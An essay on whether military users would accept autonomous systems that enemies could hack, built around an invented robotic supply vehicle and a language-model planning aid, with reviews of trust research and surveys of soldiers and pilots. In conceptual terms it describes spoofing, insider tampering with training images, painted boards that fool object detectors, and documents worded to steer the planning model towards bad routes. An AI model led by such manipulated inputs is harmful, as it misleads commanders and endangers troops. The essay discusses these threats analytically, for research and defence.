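# Security against hacking and manipulation as a condition for accepting autonomous systems

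## Terms, users and a worked case

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions for a period without a person directing each one. Examples include a drone that flies a search pattern on its own and a program that gathers a day's reports and drafts a supply plan from them. Armed forces want such systems to operate in dangerous areas and to process more data than a human staff could handle in time. An enemy may try to break in and take control of a system or feed it false information, and some soldiers and commanders would refuse any system where that is possible.

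The word "autonomous" has no settled meaning in military use, a problem raised in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Some people use it to mean what a machine can do, others what its owners let it do. For weapons, the main American text is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A White House memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the wording may change. The definition in the first sentence above is wider than the Pentagon's because it also covers unarmed machines and software used only in an office.

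### An invented ground vehicle

In this invented case, a manufacturer offers an infantry platoon a small tracked vehicle that hauls ammunition and water forward, brings wounded soldiers back and scouts the route ahead. The vehicle has a camera and an object detector, software that picks out people, vehicles and obstacles in the video. It finds its position by satellite navigation. An operator supervises it over a radio link, and the supplier sends software updates every few weeks. At headquarters, a planning aid built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) proposes routes and timings based on the reports and orders it receives. The army is also considering a version of the vehicle with a machine gun.

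This vehicle is hypothetical but plausible. Army guidance of October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As for the planning aid, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer on a network of AI agents his office is building to get information to commanders faster.

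Adding the machine gun would change the danger and also bring the supply vehicle under the Department of Defense's directive, which does not apply to unarmed platforms. If the gun chose its own targets, senior officials would in most cases have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require this approval for a gun that fires only at targets an operator has selected.

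The difference between those two versions can be small. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that could count as autonomous by some measures, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on an attack, as Just Security recounts. Where only doctrine or a software setting restricts a weapon, the restriction binds the crew but may not stop an intruder from using the full capability already built into the machine.

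A user is anyone who must rely on the system. This includes the operator with the control unit, the commander who sends the vehicle out and the soldiers who walk beside it. Those soldiers have no controls, probably had no say in the purchase and are closest to the vehicle if something goes wrong.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Much of the research on trust in machines starts from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work from psychology, sociology and engineering. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Because trust in this sense involves vulnerability, a soldier who follows the vehicle across a field has to decide whether to trust it, while a clerk who reads about it in an office only has an opinion of it.

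Reliance is a behaviour. The platoon relies on the vehicle when it lets the vehicle choose the path. Lee and See placed trust and reliance in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust the vehicle and still drive it by hand because there is no time to set up the automatic mode, or because they think they drive better. A soldier under orders may also rely on a machine they do not trust.

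Acceptance is the willingness to have the system deployed and to use it when it is available. It belongs with intentions, in the middle of that chain. Some researchers would call this trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's much-cited 1995 definition treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, a later paper on trust in AI, joins the two definitions in a simple model in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. In this model, the platoon could think as highly of the vehicle after the gun is added as before and still stop accepting it, because the worst possible outcome has become much worse.

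The aim is for people's trust in a system to match how well it performs in the conditions at hand, rather than to be as high as possible. Lee and See called this match between trust and the automation's capabilities "calibration". Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. However, a later review by Mehrotra, Degachi, Vereschak and colleagues notes that researchers still have no single definition of "appropriate" trust in AI.

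*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapon systems, describes both errors, with some people accepting a machine's decisions even when they are unjust and others constantly watching and overriding it. More than half of the articles were position papers, so the review is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how soldiers behave.

Calibration is hard because the vehicle's ability varies. Suppose its detector finds 95 obstacles in 100 by day and 60 at dusk. An operator who trusts it only slightly less at dusk has what Lee and See called poor resolution, meaning that a large change in ability produces a small change in trust. They also wanted trust to have functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity means that trust follows the separate parts, so the operator can doubt the camera and keep using the satellite position.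 Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes from moment to moment.

An attack strains temporal specificity the most. Dusk falls gradually and visibly, whereas an attacker can change the vehicle's capabilities in a second and has good reason to hide the change. The user would have to lower their trust when the evidence for doing so is missing or false.

It also matters what the trust rests on. Lee and See named three bases:

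- performance, or what the automation does and has done;
- process, or how it works and whether that suits the situation;
- purpose, or why its designers built it and whether people are using it within that intent.

A platoon that has watched fifty good supply runs has the first basis for trust, knowledge of the vehicle's performance. That record is worth something, but the runs tested the vehicle against mud and bad light, not against an enemy who can choose when to attack. Knowledge of process helps more, since an operator who knows that the vehicle steers by satellite signals knows what an enemy might interfere with. A takeover destroys the basis in purpose, because the vehicle may run as smoothly as before while serving someone else. Lee and See reported that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, so a platoon that has only a good track record to rely on might swing from full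 confidence to none after one bad day.

However, people who trust automation are not always worse at noticing its failures. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This is a single result, which Lee and See called unexpected, and the experiment tested automation failures rather than enemy attacks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the most suspicious soldier makes the best operator.

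### Four events that look the same from outside

Suppose the vehicle is leading the platoon along a track when it turns left and heads for a ditch. The operator sees it going the wrong way, but at least four things could have caused the turn.

The first is an ordinary malfunction, such as a worn part or a programming error. Nobody intended it.

The second is a compromise, a state in which an attacker can read, change or control part of the system without authorization. Here, an attacker has got into the system and altered the steering commands. Reading alone also counts, so a compromise may have no visible effect. For example, the vehicle could run perfectly for a month while the enemy copied its position every minute.

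Spoofing means sending a system false signals that it accepts as genuine. For example, a nearby transmitter might imitate navigation satellites, causing a vehicle's receiver to compute a position forty metres off. The vehicle then steers towards the wrong place, even though every component is working as designed.

An adversarial input is an image, object, signal or text designed to cause a wrong output, again without breaking into the system. For example, a painted board beside the track might make the detector report a wall where there is open road. The difference from spoofing can be slight, and it is easiest to see at headquarters. A false report sent under a real unit's call sign is spoofing, because its stated source is false. A document worded to steer the language model towards a bad route is an adversarial input, even if everyone knows who wrote it.

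The Department of Defense groups all of this under the term "failure", and the causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming (which drowns out a signal instead of forging one), spoofing and decoys. This makes sense for a designer, since a vehicle in a ditch is a loss whatever put it there. The definition also sensibly covers "actual or perceived" loss of function, because a platoon that wrongly believes an enemy has taken over its vehicle has still lost the use of it.

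The operator needs to distinguish the causes because they leave different things intact. Under spoofing, the camera and the radio may still be reliable. A painted board causes harm only where it stands. After a compromise, the operator cannot trust even the vehicle's status display. Testers can estimate the rate of malfunctions from past operation, but an opponent chooses when the other three happen.

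Attackers can also be divided into outsiders and insiders. An outsider has no legitimate access and must either break in or interfere with the sensors from a distance. An insider is a person or supplier with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else has stolen. For the vehicle, that could be a mechanic with a maintenance laptop, an engineer at the firm that sends the updates, or a contractor who tampers with the pictures used to train the detector. Stolen access counts as inside even when the thief is an enemy officer a thousand kilometres away, because the password is valid and the system has no basis for refusing it. Either kind of attacker can compromise the vehicle, so one with a well-protected radio may still be vulnerable to its own supplier.

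### What each user stands to lose

- The operator could lose control of the vehicle, and could give away their own position if the enemy reads the radio link. They may also have to answer for what it did while someone else was steering.
- The soldiers beside it could lose their lives. A detector that misses a person is dangerous enough with several hundred kilograms of vehicle behind it, and a false route could lead the platoon into an ambush. They have the least information about the state of the machine.
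- The commander could lose the mission, and perhaps more than one vehicle, since a single bad update could reach every vehicle of the type.
- The planning staff could lose the secrecy of their plans. They could also pass on a bad plan with plausible reasons attached, and the units that receive it would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Most of these losses are undelivered supplies, people in the wrong place and leaked secrets when the vehicle is unarmed, but an attacker who gains control of it with the gun mounted has a weapon in the middle of the platoon.

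### Veto or merit

A veto condition is a requirement that a system must meet to be accepted, whatever its other merits. A user can treat security as a veto condition or weigh it against the system's other strengths and weaknesses. The same systems can rank in opposite order under these two rules. The table gives invented figures for two supply vehicles over 100 trips each.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
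|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | 70 | 90 |
| Trips lost to breakdown | 30 | 6 |
| Trips lost to enemy attack | 0 | 4 |
| Security as a veto | accept | refuse |
| Security weighed, all lost trips equal | second | first |

Someone who applies the veto takes A and sends soldiers on foot with the missing 30 loads. Someone who weighs takes B.

Weighing does not force anyone to count all losses alike. Let a trip lost to attack be *w* times as bad as a trip lost to breakdown. The cost of A is then 30, and the cost of B is 6 + 4*w*. The two are equal at *w* = 6, so B remains the better choice as long as a hostile loss is less than six times as bad as a breakdown. For crates of water that seems a safe bet. For a machine gun among friendly troops, six looks far too low, and a person who weighs would end up with A as well. A veto behaves like a *w* with no upper limit: however rare the attacks on B,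 A wins. (The zero for A is an assumption of the example. No tester could promise it.)

The Pentagon's directive balances risk against mission objectives. It defines minimising failure as making unintended attacks rare enough, and their effects small enough, to be acceptable while the weapon can still do its job. It specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. A risk can still be too high to accept, but below that limit mission objectives also count.

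Soldiers may apply a stricter rule of their own. AUSA's *Soldier's Trust Required for Autonomous Systems* reports that Philip Perconti, then director of the US Army Research Laboratory, warned a conference that data can be hacked and signals altered in the field, and that soldiers will then lose trust in the systems and turn them off. This was a prediction, with no count of soldiers to support it. If he was right, officials could approve Vehicle B on a sensible calculation and the platoon could still decline to use it.

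## What users say they require and what they do

Perconti warns that soldiers will turn off systems they think an enemy can tamper with. Researchers could check this by asking soldiers or by watching them, and so far they have mostly asked. Some users say they worry about hacking, usually as one concern among several. But none of the studies reports how many people, if any, would refuse an otherwise good system because an enemy could hack it, and most asked questions that could not have revealed this.

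### What pilots and soldiers bring up themselves

The most direct evidence comes from American fighter pilots. Interviewers spoke to 131 F-16 pilots at nine units and 35 F-22 pilots at two. The pilots read descriptions of two future systems. One was a collision-avoidance system that would predict the paths of nearby aircraft and take over the controls if a mid-air crash was imminent. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and follow high-level orders from the lead pilot. The interviewers asked for the biggest barrier to trusting each system, and pilots could name more than one barrier.

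Some pilots said that an enemy might hack the wingman, but this was not among the main barriers for either group. F-16 and F-22 pilots both named extra workload and the lack of a human decision-maker as main barriers. F-16 pilots also named poor reliability, while F-22 pilots doubted whether the aircraft could adapt to new constraints. Other worries included the wingman flying into the pilot's own aircraft. For the collision-avoidance system, pilots worried mostly about performance, especially that it would interrupt a manoeuvre they had good reason to make.

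Some of these pilots were already worried about hacking, since nobody had prompted them to think about it. The low ranking is harder to interpret. The wingman existed only as a written description, and a busy pilot can easily imagine having one more aircraft to manage. The interviewers did not ask whether pilots would fly beside a wingman that an enemy could take over, so a pilot who answered "workload" may still have been unwilling to do so.

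Ground troops gave similar answers. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected the views of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some filled in the questionnaires after field exercises and others online. There were four questionnaires:

- 88 people gave written answers to 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons;
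- 140 rated their agreement with 10 statements about robots on the battlefield;
- 22 stated how confident an AI would have to be before they would act on its output, for three kinds of target;
- 10 answered similar questions under stricter and looser rules for opening fire.

The weaknesses these soldiers saw were technical unreliability, malfunction, weather, battery life, network connectivity and poor adaptability to unexpected events. The published summary does not mention hacking. Some respondents said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let the AI identify, target and engage by itself. The reasons for the refusals are in the written answers, which the summary condenses so heavily that it would not show whether any soldier refused because of hacking.

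*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a slide presentation on the same data, lists the jobs that soldiers had in mind for such machines. These include carrying loads, evacuating casualties and scouting, and are close to the jobs of the invented supply vehicle. The soldiers most often advised engineers to make the machine simple and reliable and not let it slow the unit down. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". The soldiers also asked for kill switches, emergency stops and a display of the system's status.

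That soldier may have had a malfunction in mind, or an enemy takeover, or both. Some of the written answers demanded 100% accuracy in identifying friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. This reads as a veto condition, and an enemy who seized the weapon could violate it as easily as a bad sensor could. Some soldiers may therefore already hold a security veto without using the word "hacking", because they rule out such errors whatever the cause. A designer who read only the summary would work on the sensor and might neglect to secure the radio link.

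An article from the U.S. Naval Institute explicitly lists network and data security among the things naval aviators need before they can trust an AI system's operations, along with familiar certification standards and an AI that shows when conditions may strain its judgement. The article argues that aviators should want these things but gives no figures on how many do.

### Surveys that offer a list of risks

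When researchers supply a list of items, respondents can only rate what is on it. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Almost all were between 18 and 24, and most had little experience outside the academy. Galliott and Wyatt, who ran the survey, believed it was the largest of serving military personnel on the subject at the time.

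The survey first asked whether respondents would deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots at four levels of independence. If a human operator controlled every function, only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. If the robot could also perform some preprogrammed functions by itself, the figure was 6%. At the third level, the robot could decide how to use force within predefined areas without direct oversight, and the share who were at least somewhat willing fell to 51.7%. The fourth robot could set its own tasks in any environment with no human input. Galliott and Wyatt say that a majority would not deploy with it. But their figures for those unwilling or somewhat unwilling are 41.9% in the Navy, 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force, or about 47% overall, so there is a majority only if unsure respondents count as refusing.

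The respondents then rated how important 13 risks were to their willingness to deploy.

| Risk | Rated "important" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of targeting and identification | over 86% |
| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Effect on unit cohesion | 45.4% |

Galliott and Wyatt do not mention hacking when they discuss these results. The closest item is loss of human control, which they interpret as a fear that the machine would go rogue. But a cadet who feared that an enemy would take control of the machine could have chosen the same item. Testing the software's decisions might reassure cadets who worry about the machine going rogue, but it would do little for those who worry about an enemy takeover.

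The ratings also cluster at the high end. Most respondents rated every one of the 13 risks as at least somewhat important, which is easy to do when a high rating doesn't commit them to anything. Even if hacking had scored 90%, nobody could tell from that number how many cadets would refuse the robot because of it and how many would accept it despite their concern.

In a separate article about design, Galliott and Wyatt asked future officers about ten factors, including how easy a system is to use, how well the user understands it and whether the robot can confirm that it has understood a command. They concluded that robust, transparent and reliable decision-making and a real ability to monitor the system mattered more to trusted deployment than ease of use. None of the ten factors directly concerns hacking, but a means of finding out who authorised a robot's actions comes close. An officer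 would want that for accountability in any case, and it would also be useful if nobody on the officer's own side had authorised the actions.

Research on the general public has the same gap. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment on American attitudes to "killer robots", tested how views responded to three concerns: accidents, unclear responsibility for bad outcomes and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Accidents mattered most. An attack can cause the same damage as an accident, but the experiment did not separate the two, so it cannot show whether people object more when an enemy is the cause.

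### Officers who trade one feature against another

When people rate features one by one, they can rate every feature as important. Researchers can avoid this with a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent judges several complete descriptions of a system whose features vary at random. The researchers then compare the average response to descriptions that include a feature with the average for those that do not. Because the features were assigned at random, they can attribute the difference to that feature.

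*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes such an experiment, run in October 2023 with nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the services send officers they may promote to general or admiral. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enhanced technology in a hypothetical war. The scenarios varied in nine attributes, covering how the technology was used, what resulted and who oversaw it. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, giving more than 800 ratings in total.

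The officers trusted the technology more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and worked under human supervision, and when it protected civilians and friendly forces, contributed more to the mission and complied with international law. Trust fell sharply when the technology was both lethal and fully autonomous. None of the attributes that Lushenko describes concerns hacking, spoofing or deception, so the experiment cannot measure how much security affects trust. The officers had to make their own assumptions about security. Some of their distrust of autonomous strikes could be fear of a takeover, but the data cannot show how much.

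Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, applied the same method, again with war college officers in October 2023, to AI that helps leaders with strategic decisions. The main influences again fell under technical specifications, effectiveness and oversight. In this paper he defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected, which is closer to acceptance than to the attitude Lee and See described. Because this definition ties trust to expected performance, an officer who thinks about enemy interference at all should include it in that expectation.

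The officers' comments in the battlefield study are almost more useful here than the averages, which combine answers from officers who reasoned in different ways and cannot show the difference. One officer distrusted any system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. This officer was weighing civilian lives against soldiers' lives, at a rate of one for one. Another set a threshold, wanting precision above 95% for strike systems without an accountable human, and nothing in the comment suggests that other merits could make up for 94%.

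Lushenko also gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in university officer training. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with a less accurate system, especially when it contributed most to the mission. It is unknown whether a system's contribution to the mission would also make them more willing to accept a security flaw.

### Why the method changes the answer

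People answer an open question with what comes to mind, so they may leave out a condition they take for granted. Few car buyers, when asked for their biggest worry about a new car, would say that it might have no brakes, yet nearly all would refuse a car without them. Similarly, a pilot who assumes that the Air Force would never field an easily hacked wingman may not mention security, but would still refuse to fly with a wingman that was easy to hack. Answers can also exaggerate how much a condition matters. Someone may mention hacking first because it was in last week's news and still use the system every day.

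A rating scale has the advantage that everyone considers the same items. But it prompts people to worry about things they had not thought of, and lets them call an item important without giving anything up.

The same group of soldiers can also seem strict or lenient depending on how the question is asked. In open answers collected by Mezzacappa and colleagues, people wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%. On a questionnaire about the confidence an AI would need to report before soldiers acted, the mean answers for specified targets and stages of an attack were 70–80%. The two sets of answers measure different things and come from small samples, so the gap is weak evidence, but it would be expected if people state absolute standards in general and relax them in particular cases.

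The wording of a question also has a measurable effect on the answers. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) draws on moral psychology to explain how framing can bias measures of opinion on autonomous weapons. Galliott and Wyatt cite an example from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found in 2016 that 48% of his respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition dropped to 27% when the weapons protected American soldiers and were more effective than remotely operated ones. Roughly 21 in every 100 people therefore held an objection that these benefits could overcome. The remaining 27 might include people who would object whatever the benefit, but also people who would have changed their minds for a larger one.

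Conjoint experiments handle such trade-offs well, but a simple average of their results can completely hide a veto, meaning that some people refuse any vehicle with a security flaw. Suppose that 60% of soldiers accept a secure vehicle and 48% accept the same vehicle with a known security flaw. The drop of 12 percentage points could occur because 20% of soldiers refuse anything hackable and the flaw makes no difference to the rest (80% of 60 is 48), or because nobody has a veto and the flaw makes everyone a little less willing.

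To tell these apart, researchers have to make the vehicle much better in every other respect and see how the gap changes. The table shows invented figures for the share of soldiers who accept the vehicle.

| | Ordinary vehicle, secure | Ordinary vehicle, flawed | Excellent vehicle, secure | Excellent vehicle, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five has a veto | 60% | 48% | 90% | 72% |
| Everyone weighs | 60% | 48% | 90% | 85% |

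If one in five soldiers rejects any vehicle with the flaw, however good it is otherwise, the gap widens to 18 points. If every soldier weighs the flaw against the vehicle's strengths, the gap shrinks to 5 points. The 85% assumes a logistic model, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no choices, in which the flaw lowers the log-odds of acceptance by the same amount for both vehicles. An analyst who reported only the flaw's average effect on the ordinary vehicle would have no evidence of whether some soldiers reject the flaw outright or all of them weigh it.

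Looking at individuals instead of averages helps only if each person judges enough cases. In a design with nine scenarios, perhaps four would describe a hackable system. A respondent who refused all four might be unwilling to accept any hackable system, but someone who refuses 70% of systems regardless of security would also refuse all four by chance about 24% of the time.

### Worry and use among drivers and pilots

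Civilian surveys show that people can be afraid of a machine and still plan to use it. Researchers from Trinity surveyed 1,233 adults about autonomous cars, as Engineers Ireland reports. Well over half were worried or very worried. Hacking was one of five specific fears, beside system failure and the way the cars would deal with cyclists, pedestrians and other vehicles. Even so, fewer people said they would reject the cars than said they would use them. (Engineers Ireland prints 39% for both groups, so one figure must be wrong and the size of the difference is unclear.)

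Willingness also depends on how firm a commitment the question asks for. In The Harris Poll UK's *We’ll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them*, 40% of British adults would consider taking a driverless taxi in a city, but only 18% of urban respondents were very likely to. The pollster found that stated willingness to use the taxis was consistently higher than emotional comfort with them. A passenger can get out of a taxi and never order another, but a soldier may have no say in whether the supply vehicle comes along.

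The best record of how military users behave with autonomous systems concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It takes control of a fighter when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so pilots have to accept that software will sometimes override them. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of Air Force Research Laboratory surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots.

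| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | varied widely, moderate at best | about 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | moderate to high | about 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | very high and universal | about 34% |

In the first year, some units flew with the system off. Others turned it off only for certain tasks, such as formation flying. Acceptance can therefore depend on the task. Then the system began to save lives. A video of one student's rescue spread through the pilot community, and Lyons calls it a tipping point. Trust rose as pilots learned when the system would activate and engineers prepared a fix for its nuisance activations.

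A survey from the first year would have poorly predicted pilots' views in the third. The 131 F-16 pilots who discussed the autonomous wingman were probably the ones interviewed in the second year, since the numbers match and those interviews dealt mainly with ground collision avoidance. Their doubts about a wingman they had never flown with might fade in the same way.

This seems plausible for doubts about workload or reliability. Doubts about hacking are different because a rescue video, like the invented vehicle's fifty good supply runs, shows only that the system works when nobody is attacking it. The ground-collision record suggests that experience can overcome users' reluctance when it stems from concerns about performance, but it is not evidence that experience can do the same for concerns about security.

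### One drone maker, two armies

DJI, a Chinese company, makes small camera drones that are cheap and easy to fly. In a memorandum of 2 August 2017, the US Army ordered units to stop using all DJI products, citing increased awareness of cyber vulnerabilities. Units had to uninstall the company's applications, remove batteries and storage media, and put the equipment away until further instructions.

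This appears to be a security veto by headquarters rather than by the units using the drones. The memorandum described DJI's drones as the most widely used commercial drones of their type in the Army, which means that many units had accepted a convenient foreign product. They may not have known about the vulnerabilities, or may have known and not cared much. Either way, the order shows what an institution would refuse once its specialists had studied the risk, but it isn't evidence that soldiers would have refused by themselves.

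DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope that could pick up signals from its drones and show the position of both the drone and its pilot. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly accused Russia of using DJI's technology in its attacks and asked the company to act. DJI denied supporting the Russian war effort, and the following month it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. Ukrainian units kept flying DJI drones in large numbers, even though a pilot whose position leaked could come under artillery fire.

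The two armies probably acted differently in large part because grounding their drones had different consequences. In 2017 the US Army could ground its DJI drones with some inconvenience and lost training. A Ukrainian platoon that grounded its drones in 2022 could no longer see over the next tree line, and it had few substitutes. If users keep a security requirement when it is easy to meet but drop it when meeting it would seriously harm them, they are weighing it against other needs, however absolute the wording of the order. This is an interpretation, since there are only two cases and the armies differ in many other ways.

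Neither case settles whether soldiers would accept the supply vehicle, let alone the armed version. A person steers these drones most of the time, and the main fear was that they would leak data or give away a position, not that an enemy would turn them on their owners. A platoon can manage without a small drone, but a hijacked machine gun a few metres away could kill its soldiers, who may well refuse that risk even if they tolerate the risk of losing a drone.

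### A study that could find a veto

A commander who wants to know whether troops would refuse a hackable vehicle could run a study based on the earlier choice between Vehicle A and Vehicle B. Out of 100 trips, Vehicle A loses 30 to breakdowns, while Vehicle B loses 6 to breakdowns and 4 to attacks.

1. Ask an open question about what would make the soldier refuse a vehicle, before anyone mentions hacking. This records the concern without a prompt.
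2. Offer the choice between A and B, with the figures stated and the consequences of an attack described. "It can be hacked" is too vague, since one soldier will imagine a stolen map and another a hijacked gun.
3. If the soldier refuses B, lower its losses to attack and ask again: first 1 trip in 100, then 1 in 1,000.
4. Repeat the questions with the same harm from a malfunction instead of an enemy.
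5. Repeat them for the armed version, and for the case where the only alternative is to carry the loads on foot.

The answers in step 3 put bounds on *w*, the weight a soldier gives to a loss to attack. If B loses *a* trips in 100 to attack, its cost is 6 + *aw*, and a soldier who weighs costs will prefer it to A if *w* is below 24/*a*. Someone who refuses B at 4 losses in 100 and accepts it at 1 in 100 has a *w* between 6 and 24. Someone who still refuses at 1 in 1,000 has a *w* of at least 240, which is in practice a veto.

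The other explanation for a stubborn refusal is that the soldier does not believe an attack rate based on past trips. The interviewer should ask what rate the soldier expects. A soldier who expects 10 losses in 100 and refuses may be weighing the risk sensibly, and better evidence could change the answer.

Step 4 separates a security veto from a dislike of risk in general. Security has special status for a soldier who accepts B when a loose wire sends it into the ditch but refuses it when an enemy does. It has no special status for a soldier who refuses B in both cases.

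The sample has to be large enough to include members of a small minority. If 5% of soldiers hold a veto, a random group of 10 has about a 60% chance of including none of them, and a group of 22 has about a 32% chance. The two smallest questionnaires that Mezzacappa and colleagues used had 10 and 22 respondents. With 88 people the chance drops to about 1%, though the estimate of how many soldiers hold a veto would still be rough.

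Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded from their own mistakes that future questions should be simpler and concern a specific system that soldiers have used or at least seen demonstrated, so that the answers depend less on abstract speculation. This also applies to questions about security, where researchers could go further and let platoons work with the vehicle for a week. Halfway through, they could tell some platoons that an authorised team of testers had broken into it and others that it had a mechanical fault of equal severity, then count how many loads each platoon still put on it.

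Junior leaders' views deserve particular attention. In the Australian survey, 189 of 365 Army cadets were unwilling, somewhat unwilling or unsure about deploying with a robot that could decide how to use force in predefined areas. Galliott and Wyatt expect that if a lieutenant does not want such a robot, the platoon will not trust it either, and will probably ignore it or leave it behind regardless of doctrine. One lieutenant's refusal could therefore keep thirty soldiers from using the robot, even though most of them might have been willing.

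## Whether a system that can be hacked may be accepted

A lieutenant who leaves a robot behind because an enemy might take it over could defend the decision with a short argument:

1. An enemy can compromise any complex software used in war.
2. An enemy who compromises a weapon can turn it on the people it should protect.
3. Nobody may ask people to rely on a weapon that an enemy can turn on them.
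4. So nobody may field a weapon that runs on complex software.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. But the premises leave out how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and what the soldiers would use instead, and most objections to the argument are based on these factors.

### Why a better weapon might be easier to hack

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, makes the strongest case for refusal because he starts from the best opposing argument. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed fitting armed robots with an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Robots do not get battle fatigue or lose their tempers, so Arkin expected them to commit fewer crimes than soldiers.

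Klincewicz answers that the governor would have to work out which facts matter in each situation, which people do easily but computers do badly. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and he illustrates it with Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that must fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and blows up. An improved robot tries to deduce every consequence of moving the wagon, including that the walls will stay the same colour, and is still deducing when the bomb goes off. Armed robots with these faults would either act rashly or do nothing.

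Klincewicz expects any program that lets an autonomous weapon obey the laws of war to be enormously complex. Complex programs contain more errors, and intruders can use some errors to take control. Making a weapon able to obey the laws of war would therefore also make it easier to hijack. He concludes that the only viable way to limit this risk is never to deploy such weapons.

Unlike the lieutenant, Klincewicz weighs one danger against another instead of relying on an absolute rule. He holds that hijacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the rules. In a footnote he concedes that he assumes this and that it needs a quantitative risk assessment, which he does not attempt. That is a large gap, since someone who thought hijackings would be rare or minor could accept everything else he says and still deploy the weapons.

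### How certain a compromise is

The link between complexity and errors is well supported. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at that rate, a program of a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors. NASA's programmers removed all the errors from the space shuttle's software, but it had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same labour would not be feasible for programs of many millions.

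Not every error lets an intruder into a system, though. Klincewicz himself accepts that some errors never have any effect. An intruder needs one that they can find, reach and exploit before someone fixes it, so the number of errors is only a rough guide to the chance of a takeover. Mathematical proof can also rule out some kinds of error in small, critical parts of a program.

The claim that an enemy can compromise any complex software is almost certainly true if "can" means "can in principle", but then it is equally true of every computer the army owns. If "can" means that a particular enemy could do it with an effort it would think worthwhile, the claim is true of only some systems, and someone has to find out which.

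The philosopher David Danks, interviewed in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, expects every autonomous weapon to have weaknesses. For him the only question is whether its makers can make it so hard to trick that the effort isn't worthwhile for an enemy. Klincewicz reads a much stricter standard into the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It called for "safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance", and he takes this to mean that the weapons should be unhackable. He objects, correctly, that nobody can build such a weapon. But an army can require protection against hacking without requiring that the protection be unbreakable.

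His historical evidence is also stronger for intrusion and interception than for hijacking. He notes that attackers have at some point got into almost every part of the military's existing computer infrastructure, and that militants in Iraq recorded the camera feeds of Predator drones. Recording a feed is serious, but it does not give the enemy control of the drone. His only possible example of a hijacking is the loss of an RQ-170 stealth drone, and he says nobody knows what happened to it.

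An army could try to prevent hacking by cutting every link to the weapon once it is deployed. Klincewicz grants that this would make hijacking difficult, perhaps impossible, but thinks it would confine the weapon to stable, predictable places such as open desert or water, where it might still need satellite navigation. Scharre objects that malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and that the owners can no longer recall the weapon after deployment. He calls full autonomy a strange choice for anyone who fears hackers, because it only somewhat reduces the chance of a break-in and could make the consequences far worse.

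Klincewicz did not explicitly consider machine learning, on which object detectors now largely rely. Most faults in a trained network are not errors in code, so an argument based on counting such errors does not cover them. The platoon is still at risk, because an enemy may be able to fool the network with a painted board without breaking into the system.

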